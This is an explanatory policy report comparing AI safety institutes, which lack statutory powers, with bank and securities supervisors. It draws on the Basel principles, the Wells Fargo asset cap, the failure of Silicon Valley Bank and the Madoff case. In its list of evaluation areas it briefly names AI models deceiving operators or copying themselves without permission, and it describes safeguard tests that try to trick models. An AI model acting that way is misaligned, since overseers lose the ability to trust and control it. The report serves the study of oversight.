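# AI safety institutes and financial supervisors: what legal powers the institutes lack and why it matters for verification

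## What are AI safety institutes, financial supervisors and statutory powers?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides the UK that now have similar bodies. The institutes mostly study the products of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, so nobody can list all its uses or misuses in advance.

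A financial supervisor is a public authority with legal powers to oversee individual banks or securities firms. Like an AI safety institute, it sends specialists to examine private firms whose mistakes could hurt people who never dealt with those firms. But a bank that refuses its supervisor access breaks the law, while in most countries a frontier AI developer may decline to show an institute anything.

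### What testing a model involves

Testers call a structured test of a model an evaluation. They set the model tasks, for instance the steps of a cyber-attack, and record how far it gets. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, lists four areas to test:

- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons
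- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of the safeguards that are meant to stop misuse
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself without permission

Tests of safeguards resemble burglary drills: staff try to trick the model into giving answers that its developer trained it to refuse.

How much testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish black-box access, where testers send in questions and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can also inspect the model's inner workings. They add that it matters whether testers see a model before or after its final tuning.

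Some testing needs little cooperation from the developer. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, recently compared models on cyber tasks and found that two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In pre-deployment testing, however, an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. Only the developer has the model at that stage, so an institute without legal powers has to ask for it.

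According to its founding paper, the institute's evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and the institute will not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

### Why governments founded the institutes

The British government gave several reasons for building its own institute. The release of ChatGPT had surprised it, and it gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise" from further advances. The companies that made the strongest models did most of the evaluations themselves, with no common standard of quality, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also use secret knowledge about weapons, which a government cannot share with a private tester.

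The UK institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It opened that November, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The US institute was set up the same month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was much smaller, with $10 million and around a dozen staff a year later. Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, Canada set aside C$50 million, and South Korea opened an institute in November 2024. UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. By November 2026 the US body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with a new official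 vocabulary that Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". It describes all three as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and "no regulatory powers".

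The study treats this lack of legal powers largely as an advantage. A body that can punish firms has to follow slow procedures to show that it acts fairly, and it attracts political fights. Without such powers, the institutes could stay small, hire quickly and concentrate on technical work. The argument is reasonable, but it rested on a short record. In October 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The study also leaves the European Union's AI Office out of the first wave, because the EU gave that office the job of enforcing the AI Act.

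### Supervising a firm and writing rules for a market

In banking, regulation means setting the rules that banks must follow, while supervision, as the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains, means overseeing the banks themselves. Examiners check whether a bank obeys the rules. Because rules can't cover every risk, they also judge whether the bank manages its risks well where no rule applies. For example, a bank might break no rule while lending far too much to one industry, and a good examiner would raise it. Examiners do not run the bank, but when they find weak risk management or inadequate resources, they require the bank to correct the problem.

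The same distinction applies to AI. A law that requires every frontier developer to publish a safety plan is regulation, while visiting one developer's offices to check whether its engineers follow the plan would be supervision.

In the United States, three federal agencies and state authorities share the supervision of banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*, a bank's charter, the legal form under which it operates, largely determines which of them is in charge. Supervision is routine and large in scale. The Cleveland Fed's examiners cover more than 200 institutions in their district alone, according to its *Federal Reserve 101* (2025).

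### Statutory power and the five-power checklist

A statutory power is an authority, granted by legislation, to require something of a firm, with a legal consequence for refusal. A law that only invites companies to share information does not create a statutory power, because they can refuse without legal consequence. A minister's informal demand does not create one either, even if the firm complies, because the authority to make it was not granted by legislation.

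The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing group of central banks and supervisors, publishes a list of the powers a bank supervisor should have, and most countries have endorsed it. *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) contains 29 principles, from which five powers give a workable checklist for comparing bank supervisors with AI safety institutes.

| Power | What the authority can do | Example from banking |
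|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Decide which firms may carry on an activity, on what conditions, and when the permission ends | An authority rejects an application for a banking licence because the proposed directors lack relevant experience. |
| Compelled information | Require a firm to hand over records and reports | A supervisor orders a bank to report its largest loans every quarter. |
| Examination | Inspect records, systems and staff, with no right for the firm to refuse | Examiners visit a bank's head office, read its loan files and question its managers. |
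| Corrective direction | Order a firm to change, limit or stop a practice | A supervisor forbids a weakened bank to pay its shareholders until it has rebuilt its capital. |
| Sanction | Impose a penalty such as a fine, a ban on an individual or the loss of a licence | A supervisor fines a bank for false reports and bars the responsible executive from the industry. |

The powers depend on one another. An authority that can only compel information has to rely on the firm's own account of itself. The Basel principles therefore expect supervisors to check banks' reports independently, through on-site examinations or outside experts, and to punish misreporting. Without a means of enforcement, a firm can treat a corrective direction as advice. Licensing differs from the other four powers because the firm must satisfy the authority before it starts operating, and it knows that the authority can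 later revoke its licence.

An authority may hold only some of the five powers. Variengien and Martinet point out that the EU's AI Office, for example, can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the AI Act. Even holding all five does not guarantee a good result. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns that supervision cannot, and should not, guarantee that banks will not fail.

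### Capacity, authority and influence

Arguments about the institutes often conflate technical capacity, legal authority and political influence, but an institute can have some of these without the others. Technical capacity is the ability to find things out, which takes skilled staff, testing tools and computing power. Legal authority means having statutory powers. Political influence is the ability to get a firm to act when no law obliges it to, because the firm wants a government's goodwill or fears what that government might do next.

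UK AISI has a great deal of technical expertise but no statutory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and other governments' institutes use Inspect, its free testing software, but it cannot compel a company to share a model. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought it was unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluations because of its limited money, talent and access to the top companies. That forecast was made two years ago about a new office and may be out of date, but it shows how a body can have legal powers and still depend on others for expertise.

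In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The administration reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute regained access after 17 days. Neither its engineers' skills nor British law had changed in that time. The institute's access depended on goodwill, so a request from another government was enough to interrupt it.

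Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses a request may face a stricter law later. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) likewise describes government status as leverage over unwilling companies. This seems right, but the leverage depends on how strongly companies believe that a law will come, and that belief can weaken after an election.

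Arrangements that rest on influence are also hard for outsiders to inspect. In an order, the US government asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (August 2026). A month later, the government had still not published the testing framework behind the order, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

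Governments can put pressure on the testers as well as on the companies. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published that November, officials at the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Basel principles, which treat this kind of pressure as a defect in a supervisor, call for operational independence written into law and no interference by government or industry. A statute can therefore give an authority both power over firms and some protection from its own government.

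### Verification, and the question

A transgovernmental network is regular cooperation among national agencies, without a treaty organisation that can command them. The Basel Committee is one, and governments announced another for the AI safety institutes in May 2024. Verification means checking whether an actor has kept a commitment, using evidence that does not depend on the actor's own word. It requires more than an evaluation. If a developer lends an institute a model for two weeks, the institute can learn a good deal about that model. But to check whether the developer later releases the same model, or keeps a promise about how its own staff use it, the institute needs evidence that is on the developer's premises.

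The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes the risks when the bodies meant to check AI developers hold none of the five powers. It praises UK AISI's work as invaluable but warns that, under a voluntary system, a developer can still launch a model that the institute has not seen, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when officials judge a model less safe than the company does. Its list of ten gaps in the British framework includes the lack of statutory powers over model access, of independent verification of safety claims, and of any power to halt a deployment.

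One argument against statutory powers, made in the IAPS study, is that a body without them is quicker and has fewer enemies. Another is that copying the powers of bank supervisors would give AI inspectors access but not the tests they need. A bank examiner can compare a loan book with long-settled accounting standards. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded at the outset that AI evaluations may be unable to establish the limits of what a model can do, or to give assurance that its safeguards work.

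## What can bank and securities supervisors make a firm do?

The Basel Core Principles describe the powers that a bank supervisor should have, but national law gives the supervisor its authority and determines whether a bank can refuse an examiner. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision first issued the principles in 1997 and has updated them three times since. They are not a treaty. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against them, but the assessments are voluntary, according to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*.

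### What the Basel principles ask of a country

Principle 1 of *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (Basel Committee, 2024) requires a country's law to let supervisors authorise banks, oversee them continuously, deal with breaches of the law and order timely corrections. The later principles, on matters such as planning visits and checking reports, depend on those powers.

Principle 1 also calls for supervisors to have full access to a bank's board, managers, staff and records, including in-person access to its premises. They must also be able to get records held by outside companies, such as cloud-computing providers.

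A supervisor can act without proving that a bank has broken a rule. It needs only to judge that the bank is engaging, or is likely to engage, in "unsafe or unsound practices" that could jeopardise the bank or the banking system. American law also uses this phrase, which covers roughly any conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal risk and so gives the supervisor wide discretion.

Under Principle 9, on techniques, supervisors should both visit banks and analyse reports at their own offices. Banks must tell the supervisor in advance about substantive changes in their activities and report serious bad news, including their own breaches of the law, as soon as they know of it. A supervisor may use outside experts but can't delegate its responsibilities to them.

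Under Principle 11, a supervisor should raise a concern early, require the bank to fix it and check that it has. If the problem is serious enough, the supervisor can restrict the bank's business, withhold approval for new activities, replace managers, arrange a takeover by a healthier institution or revoke the licence. It can penalise the individuals responsible as well as the bank.

### Permission to operate

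Under the Basel principles, only licensed and supervised institutions may take deposits from the public. An applicant has to show the licensing authority who owns it, where its starting capital comes from, its business plan and how it will control its risks. The authority also checks whether the proposed directors and senior managers are "fit and proper", which means competent, honest and free of serious conflicts of interest. It can reject the application, attach conditions, or revoke a licence obtained with false information. The bank has to keep meeting the same criteria after it opens.

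In the United States, a bank's licence is its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters national banks, and each state charters its own. A new bank that takes deposits from the public normally also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors if a bank fails, so the bank's founders usually have to satisfy two authorities. The FDIC's examiners may inspect an applicant before it becomes insured.

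In Britain, it is a crime to carry on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption. An authorised firm holds a permission that lists what it may do, and the regulator can narrow or cancel that permission on its own initiative. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally gave the regulator's functions to a single Financial Services Authority. Since 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have shared them. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and how markets work.

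### Records, visits and outside experts

Section 1820 of the US banking code, which appears in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, requires the responsible federal agency to conduct a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. The agency can wait 18 months if the bank has less than $3 billion in assets, is in good condition, faces no formal enforcement action and has not recently changed hands. In alternate years, a state examination can replace the federal one.

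Examiners can question people under oath. They can also examine a bank's affiliates, the companies under common ownership with it, as far as needed to understand how each affiliate affects the bank. If an affiliate refuses, the bank owes a penalty of up to $5,000 a day. Under section 1818 of *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, anyone who wilfully defies an agency's subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents, faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fines are too small to matter much to a large bank, but the prison term could deter its executives from refusing.

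The British provisions on information set no timetable. *Powers to gather information* (2021), the relevant part of the 2000 act, lets either regulator send a firm a written notice that names the documents it wants and sets a reasonable deadline. An officer with written authorisation can demand documents "without delay". The regulator may also require the firm to have its information verified. These powers extend to other companies in the same group and to firms that have given up their authorisation. They cover only material that the regulator reasonably needs for its legal functions.

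The PRA can also demand information from a company it does not supervise, such as one that provides a service to banks, if it believes that the service or its failure would pose a serious threat to the stability of the financial system. Except in urgent cases, the law requires the PRA to warn the company first, give its reasons and consider the company's reply.

A British financial regulator that lacks the expertise to judge what it sees at a firm can bring in outside experts at the firm's expense. Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the regulator order the firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a computer-security specialist, or appoint the expert itself. If the firm hires the expert, the regulator must nominate or approve the choice. The firm and its relevant service providers must give the expert reasonable help, and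 a court can enforce that duty by injunction.

The FCA's *Policy on the use of skilled persons* allows skilled person reports to be used to diagnose, monitor, prevent or remedy a problem. *Reports by skilled persons (section 166)* explains that if the FCA mainly wants evidence for a possible enforcement case, it instead uses its investigation powers under sections 167 and 168 of the act. Its investigators can require people to attend interviews and hand over documents, and a court can treat refusing without a valid excuse as contempt.

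Skilled-person reports depend on a supply of competent experts who are independent of the firm. Accountancy has that supply, but few such experts test frontier AI models.

### Orders, removals and penalties

If an American banking agency believes that a bank is breaking the law or engaging in an unsafe practice, or is about to, the agency can serve a notice of charges and hold a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. If the evidence supports the charges, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, which takes effect after another 30 days. When waiting would endanger the bank or its depositors, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order.

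A cease-and-desist order can require a bank to do things as well as stop them. The agency can make the bank sell assets, cancel contracts, hire qualified staff and, in some cases, compensate people who lost money. It can also "restrict the growth of the institution", a phrase that became important in the Wells Fargo case.

To remove a director or an employee, an agency must prove misconduct that damaged the bank, put depositors' interests at risk or benefited the individual. It must also prove that the person acted dishonestly, or with wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The resulting ban normally covers every insured bank in the country, and anyone who knowingly violates it faces up to five years in prison. The agency can still bring a case up to six years after the person resigns.

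The statute allows fines of up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation and $25,000 a day for more serious conduct, such as a violation that forms part of a pattern. For knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss or gain, the daily maximum is $1 million for an individual and the lesser of $1 million or 1% of assets for a bank. The agencies adjust these dollar amounts upwards for inflation.

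British regulators can fine a firm whatever amount they consider appropriate, ban individuals from financial work and add restrictions to a firm's permission. Firms in Britain and the United States can challenge such decisions before a judge, but in the United States an appeal against a final order doesn't suspend the order unless the court decides it should.

### How securities regulators differ

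Bank supervisors mainly try to keep banks safe and sound. Securities regulators mainly try to ensure that investors receive honest information and fair treatment, and they usually have no duty to keep an individual firm in business. The two therefore use the five powers in different proportions.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers brokers and the larger investment advisers. These advisers can't lawfully operate without registering, but registration is less demanding than getting a bank charter. An adviser files a detailed public form, and the SEC does not approve its business plan first. The law also doesn't require annual examinations. The SEC oversees thousands of advisers and examines a sample each year, usually well under a fifth. It chooses them largely by risk, so an adviser that appears low-risk may go years without an examination.

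The SEC relies more on litigation. Its investigators can subpoena documents and testimony from almost anyone, licensed or not, but they need a court to compel someone who refuses. If they find a violation, the SEC usually negotiates a settlement or sues. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. The SEC must therefore take contested cases of that kind to court and prove what the defendant did, whereas a bank examiner can demand changes because of what might happen in the future.

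Anyone who proposes "financial-style" supervision for AI has to choose between these two approaches. An authority modeled on the SEC would register developers, inspect some of them and go to court after violations. One modeled on a bank supervisor would visit every developer regularly and could intervene before harm occurred. The second approach needs far more staff per firm, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of investment advisers.

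### From a private finding to the loss of a licence

Supervisors rarely begin with their strongest power. In American banking, a dispute that keeps getting worse moves through roughly these steps:

1. Examiners criticise a practice in a confidential report and tell the bank's managers or board what to fix.
2. If the problem persists, the agency negotiates a written agreement with the bank. Breaking the agreement is itself a ground for an order or a fine.
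3. The agency issues a cease-and-desist order, normally in public.
4. The agency fines the bank, or removes the people responsible.
5. The FDIC ends the bank's deposit insurance after a hearing. If the bank has a national charter, the OCC must then appoint a receiver to take it over.

An agency can skip steps in an emergency, and it may use several measures at once. The law also allows an examiner's confidential criticism to become the basis of a public, enforceable order. For instance, if a bank receives a poor rating for its management and does not correct the weakness, the agency may treat that failure as an unsafe practice and start formal proceedings.

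A bank usually takes an informal request seriously because the agency can escalate, which would make the remedy more expensive and reveal the problem to depositors and investors. Informal compliance also saves the agency the time and expense of a hearing. UK AISI can likewise ask a developer to fix a weakness in a model, but it has no power of its own to escalate if the developer declines.

Outsiders can't see the early, informal steps of supervision, so they can't easily tell whether a supervisor is being patient or timid, and some supervisors have waited too long.

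### Why firms can show supervisors sensitive material

A bank that shows examiners its worst loans needs to know that its competitors and depositors will not learn about them. American agencies treat examination reports as confidential, and a bank generally may not publish its own. The reports are also exempt from disclosure under the federal freedom-of-information law. A bank can give its supervisor a lawyer's advice and keep the right to withhold it from others, such as customers who are suing the bank. In Britain, an official who discloses a firm's confidential information without legal permission commits a crime.

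The Basel principles extend this protection to information that supervisors share. Before sharing confidential information, a supervisor must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient will keep it secret and use it only for supervision. The recipient needs the original supervisor's permission to show it to anyone else, and must be able to refuse outside demands unless they come from a court or a legislature. If the law compels disclosure, the recipient must notify the supervisor that supplied the information.

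These rules make it easier for a bank to be candid, although the bank would have to hand over the material anyway. An AI safety institute needs its promises of secrecy even more, because a developer that doubts them can decline to share. An official can be punished for leaking a model's files, but legal confidentiality can't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

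Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, faced a scandal in 2016 over what BSS's *US orders Wells Fargo to halt expansion over 'abuses'* (2018) describes as millions of phony accounts, created without customers' consent. That September, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that polices how firms treat customers, each issued orders against the bank. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank's parent company, had already found weaknesses in how the company managed risk, and by early 2018 the company had still not fully corrected them.

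On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve limited the size of Wells Fargo. Its *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) cited a strategy that emphasised sales and growth without adequate control of risk. The order capped the company's average assets over any two consecutive quarters at its total at the end of 2017, around $1.9 trillion according to Central Banking's *Fed imposes growth cap after ‘consumer abuses’ at Wells Fargo*. If its assets averaged $20 billion below the cap in one quarter, they could average $20 billion above it in the next.

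The cap did not close any line of business. The bank could still accept deposits and make consumer loans, as the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) pointed out. But once the bank reached the limit, it could expand one activity only by shrinking another. The cap was also easy to check because it used a figure the company already reported to the Fed on a standard form, whereas there is no equally settled figure for the risk of an AI model.

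To have the cap lifted, the company had to submit two plans within 60 days and then carry them out. One was for better oversight by its board and the other for better risk management. Outside experts had to review the results by 30 September 2018, and a second outside review would later test whether the improvements lasted. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to approve the plans, the experts and the scope of their work, and the company had to report its progress every quarter.

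Wells Fargo agreed to all this and gave up its rights to a hearing and to court review. On the same day, the Fed announced that the company would replace four directors by the end of the year. The order did not require those departures, according to *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Eight months earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged the Fed to use its legal power to remove 12 directors. It's hard to know how much the possibility of removal affected the negotiations, but the company changed its board without a removal order.

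In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, the Federal Reserve loosened the cap. Its *Amendment of Consent Order* let the company exclude emergency small-business loans from the calculation if it gave up the fees from the main loan programme. The supervisor could thus adjust the restriction for an event that nobody had foreseen in 2018, without lifting it.

In 2018 the OCC and the CFPB instead imposed $1 billion in penalties. Wells Fargo reported setting aside a further $800 million to cover them, which cut its first-quarter profit to $4.7 billion. The company could absorb the penalties and carry on as before, whereas the cap stayed in place until it satisfied its supervisor.

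That took far longer than the 2018 deadlines suggested it would. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* ended the cap on 30 May 2025, more than seven years after the original order. The Fed had reviewed the outside experts' assessments and carried out its own, according to its *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025). The Fed kept the rest of the 2018 order in force until the company had completed the second outside review and shown that its improvements worked. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole action on 5 March 2026.

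## Do supervisory powers find and stop problems in practice?

The Wells Fargo cap shows that a supervisor can restrain a very large bank for years. Five years after imposing it, the Federal Reserve failed to make Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a much smaller bank, fix weaknesses that Fed examiners had put in writing. SVB collapsed in March 2023 in the third-largest bank failure in US history by assets. The Fed then reviewed its own conduct and published many letters to SVB that it would normally keep secret.

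### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* (2023). About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) by Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Fed governor. Uninsured depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

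Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion of equity, but the figure would have been minus $3 billion with its bonds valued at market prices.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

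Examiners had criticised SVB for years. The Fed issues its formal findings in two grades, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, 12 of them urgent, according to a list the Fed published. The total was triple the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). Thirteen of the findings concerned computer systems and data, and six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the collapse.

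Some of the findings were close to the actual problems. In November 2021, examiners criticised SVB's internal stress test, which simulated heavy withdrawals, for unsuitable assumptions about how depositors would behave. In May 2022, they found the board, the risk managers and the internal auditors all ineffective.

That July, SVB became subject to a rule requiring it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. By the end of August, its own test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Managers blamed the shortfall on the bank's limited arrangements for turning assets into cash and called it "operational", and supervisors accepted the label. In October, managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the modelled need for cash by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew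 about the change and planned to assess it in 2023.

### Why supervisors did not escalate

American supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. From 2017 to 2021 they gave Silicon Valley Bank a 2 for management and a 1 for liquidity. They lowered its overall rating to 3 only in August 2022, then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix the problems. They were still drafting it when the bank failed almost seven months later.

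The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff could have gone further with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by recommending an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking or required an independent review. Staff could also have cited SVB for breaking a rule by having no chief risk officer for most of 2022, but they chose not to because the bank was looking for one.

The Federal Reserve called its supervisors' approach to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) "too deliberative". Staff told the Fed's reviewers that, after 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021, supervisors warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. A new team took over supervision of the bank that year. It hesitated to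 overturn its predecessors' good ratings within months, and SVB's profits also reassured it.

Staffing and the rules on bank size made this worse. In 2018, the Fed raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Between 2016 and 2022, the industry's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. At SVB, a single examiner sometimes had two or three weeks to cover interest rates, investments, liquidity and the bank's models. Yet the Fed's Board in Washington, which grades the regional Reserve Banks, rated the San Francisco Fed's relevant programmes "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

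A supervisor's review of itself deserves some suspicion, particularly when new leaders blame their predecessors' policies. The Federal Reserve concedes that the effect of the policy shift is hard to judge. Its inspector general, who investigates the Fed from within but reports separately, also concluded that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). It's less clear that faster escalation would have saved the bank. By mid-2022 SVB already held the bonds that ruined it, so an order then could have made it raise cash sooner but could not have undone the losses.

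In the same review, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the inspector general had found similar delays in many small-bank failures before SVB's, with examiners identifying the main risks but acting too late.

### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

The SEC, by contrast, never recognised Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but he was really paying older clients with newer clients' money.

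The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted two investigations and three examinations. Its staff never checked with an independent party that his trades had taken place. In one examination, they drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data, but never sent it because the data would have taken too long to review. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central depository for American shares. The depository's records would have exposed him, and he later said he had expected to be caught within days. He stayed in business until December 2008, when he ran out of money and confessed.

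The SEC could inspect Madoff's firm, subpoena documents and question him under oath. Its staff used some of these powers, but they did not understand his supposed strategy well enough to see that it was implausible, and they relied on his account without verifying it.

### What happened when the supervisors left

Inquiry reports on notorious failures can't show whether supervision usually works, because they leave out banks that corrected their mistakes and survived. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where similar banks received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

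One such situation arose in 1983, when the government moved a regional office of the Federal Home Loan Bank system from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The office supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. Of its 48 supervision employees, 37 resigned rather than move. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts in five states, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

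Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the changes at federally chartered thrifts in this district with the changes at federally chartered thrifts elsewhere. Both groups followed the same federal rules, so the main difference between them was the loss of supervisors. In the affected district:

- Risky property investments rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more than elsewhere on average, and by over 7 points by the end of 1985.
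- Thrifts grew 15% to 21% faster.
- Reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only through accounting devices. Core capital fell by about 1% of assets.
- The added risk raised the odds of failure by about 30%, or roughly 24 extra failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund.

In early 1986, the system's chairman borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of inspections, and the extra risk stopped building up. Commercial banks in the same region, which answered to other supervisors, showed no comparable change, so a regional property boom is an unlikely explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same effect when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which depended about as little on oil.

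*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, reached the same conclusions. This is strong evidence that supervision changes behaviour, although the setting was extreme. The thrifts had very little capital, had just gained permission to make riskier investments, and lost nearly all their supervisors at once. Losing a few examiners would probably affect a healthy modern bank less.

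*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) tested the effect of more ordinary differences in supervisory attention among larger banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its examiners spend extra time on the biggest banks in each. A bank can therefore receive more attention than a similar bank elsewhere because the other banks in its district are smaller. The paper matched such banks and found that those with more attention had 15% to 25% lower ratios of bad loans. It also estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

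The benefit appeared mainly in recessions, according to Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020), so a supervisor can look unnecessary for years before a downturn. Hirtle and colleagues could not observe the quality of supervision or rule out that the top-ranked banks differed in some other way. They worked for the New York Fed, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked for the Federal Reserve Board. Supervisory data are confidential, so most researchers who can use them work for the supervisors.

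### Forbearance, capture and Tarullo's assessment

Forbearance means delay in acting against a weak bank. The economist Edward Kane argued after the thrift crisis of the 1980s that supervisors had personal and political incentives to postpone closures while losses mounted. The Dallas episode suggests that a shortage of supervisors was a simpler, additional cause. Hardly any were left to act against failing thrifts in that district, and the thrifts that failed there were about three times as likely as others to have been short of required capital a year before they closed.

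Capture means that a supervisor comes to share the outlook or interests of the firms it oversees. Sam Woods, speaking as head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, said in *Clinical supervision* (2026) that banking carries an unusually high risk of capture. Supervisors deal continuously with skilled executives, and both sides want the bank to stay healthy. Woods thinks supervisors therefore need "independence of mind", which their employer has to cultivate. He also wants to keep clear rules as a safeguard against lapses in supervisors' judgement.

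Elected politicians can also discourage supervisors. In January 2006, American agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Tarullo attributes the complaints to the lack of a large group that benefits from strict supervision in good times. Borrowers want credit, and insured depositors have little to fear from a bank failure.

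Tarullo's broader argument starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency can measure the pollution that leaves a factory. Rules have to use substitutes, such as the amount of capital a bank holds, and a bank can satisfy the rule while its risk grows. For example, an early international standard required no capital for credit lines of up to one year, so banks offered many lines that lasted just under a year. Tarullo thinks the proper job of supervisors is to find such gaps, which takes access to the bank and a good deal of judgement.

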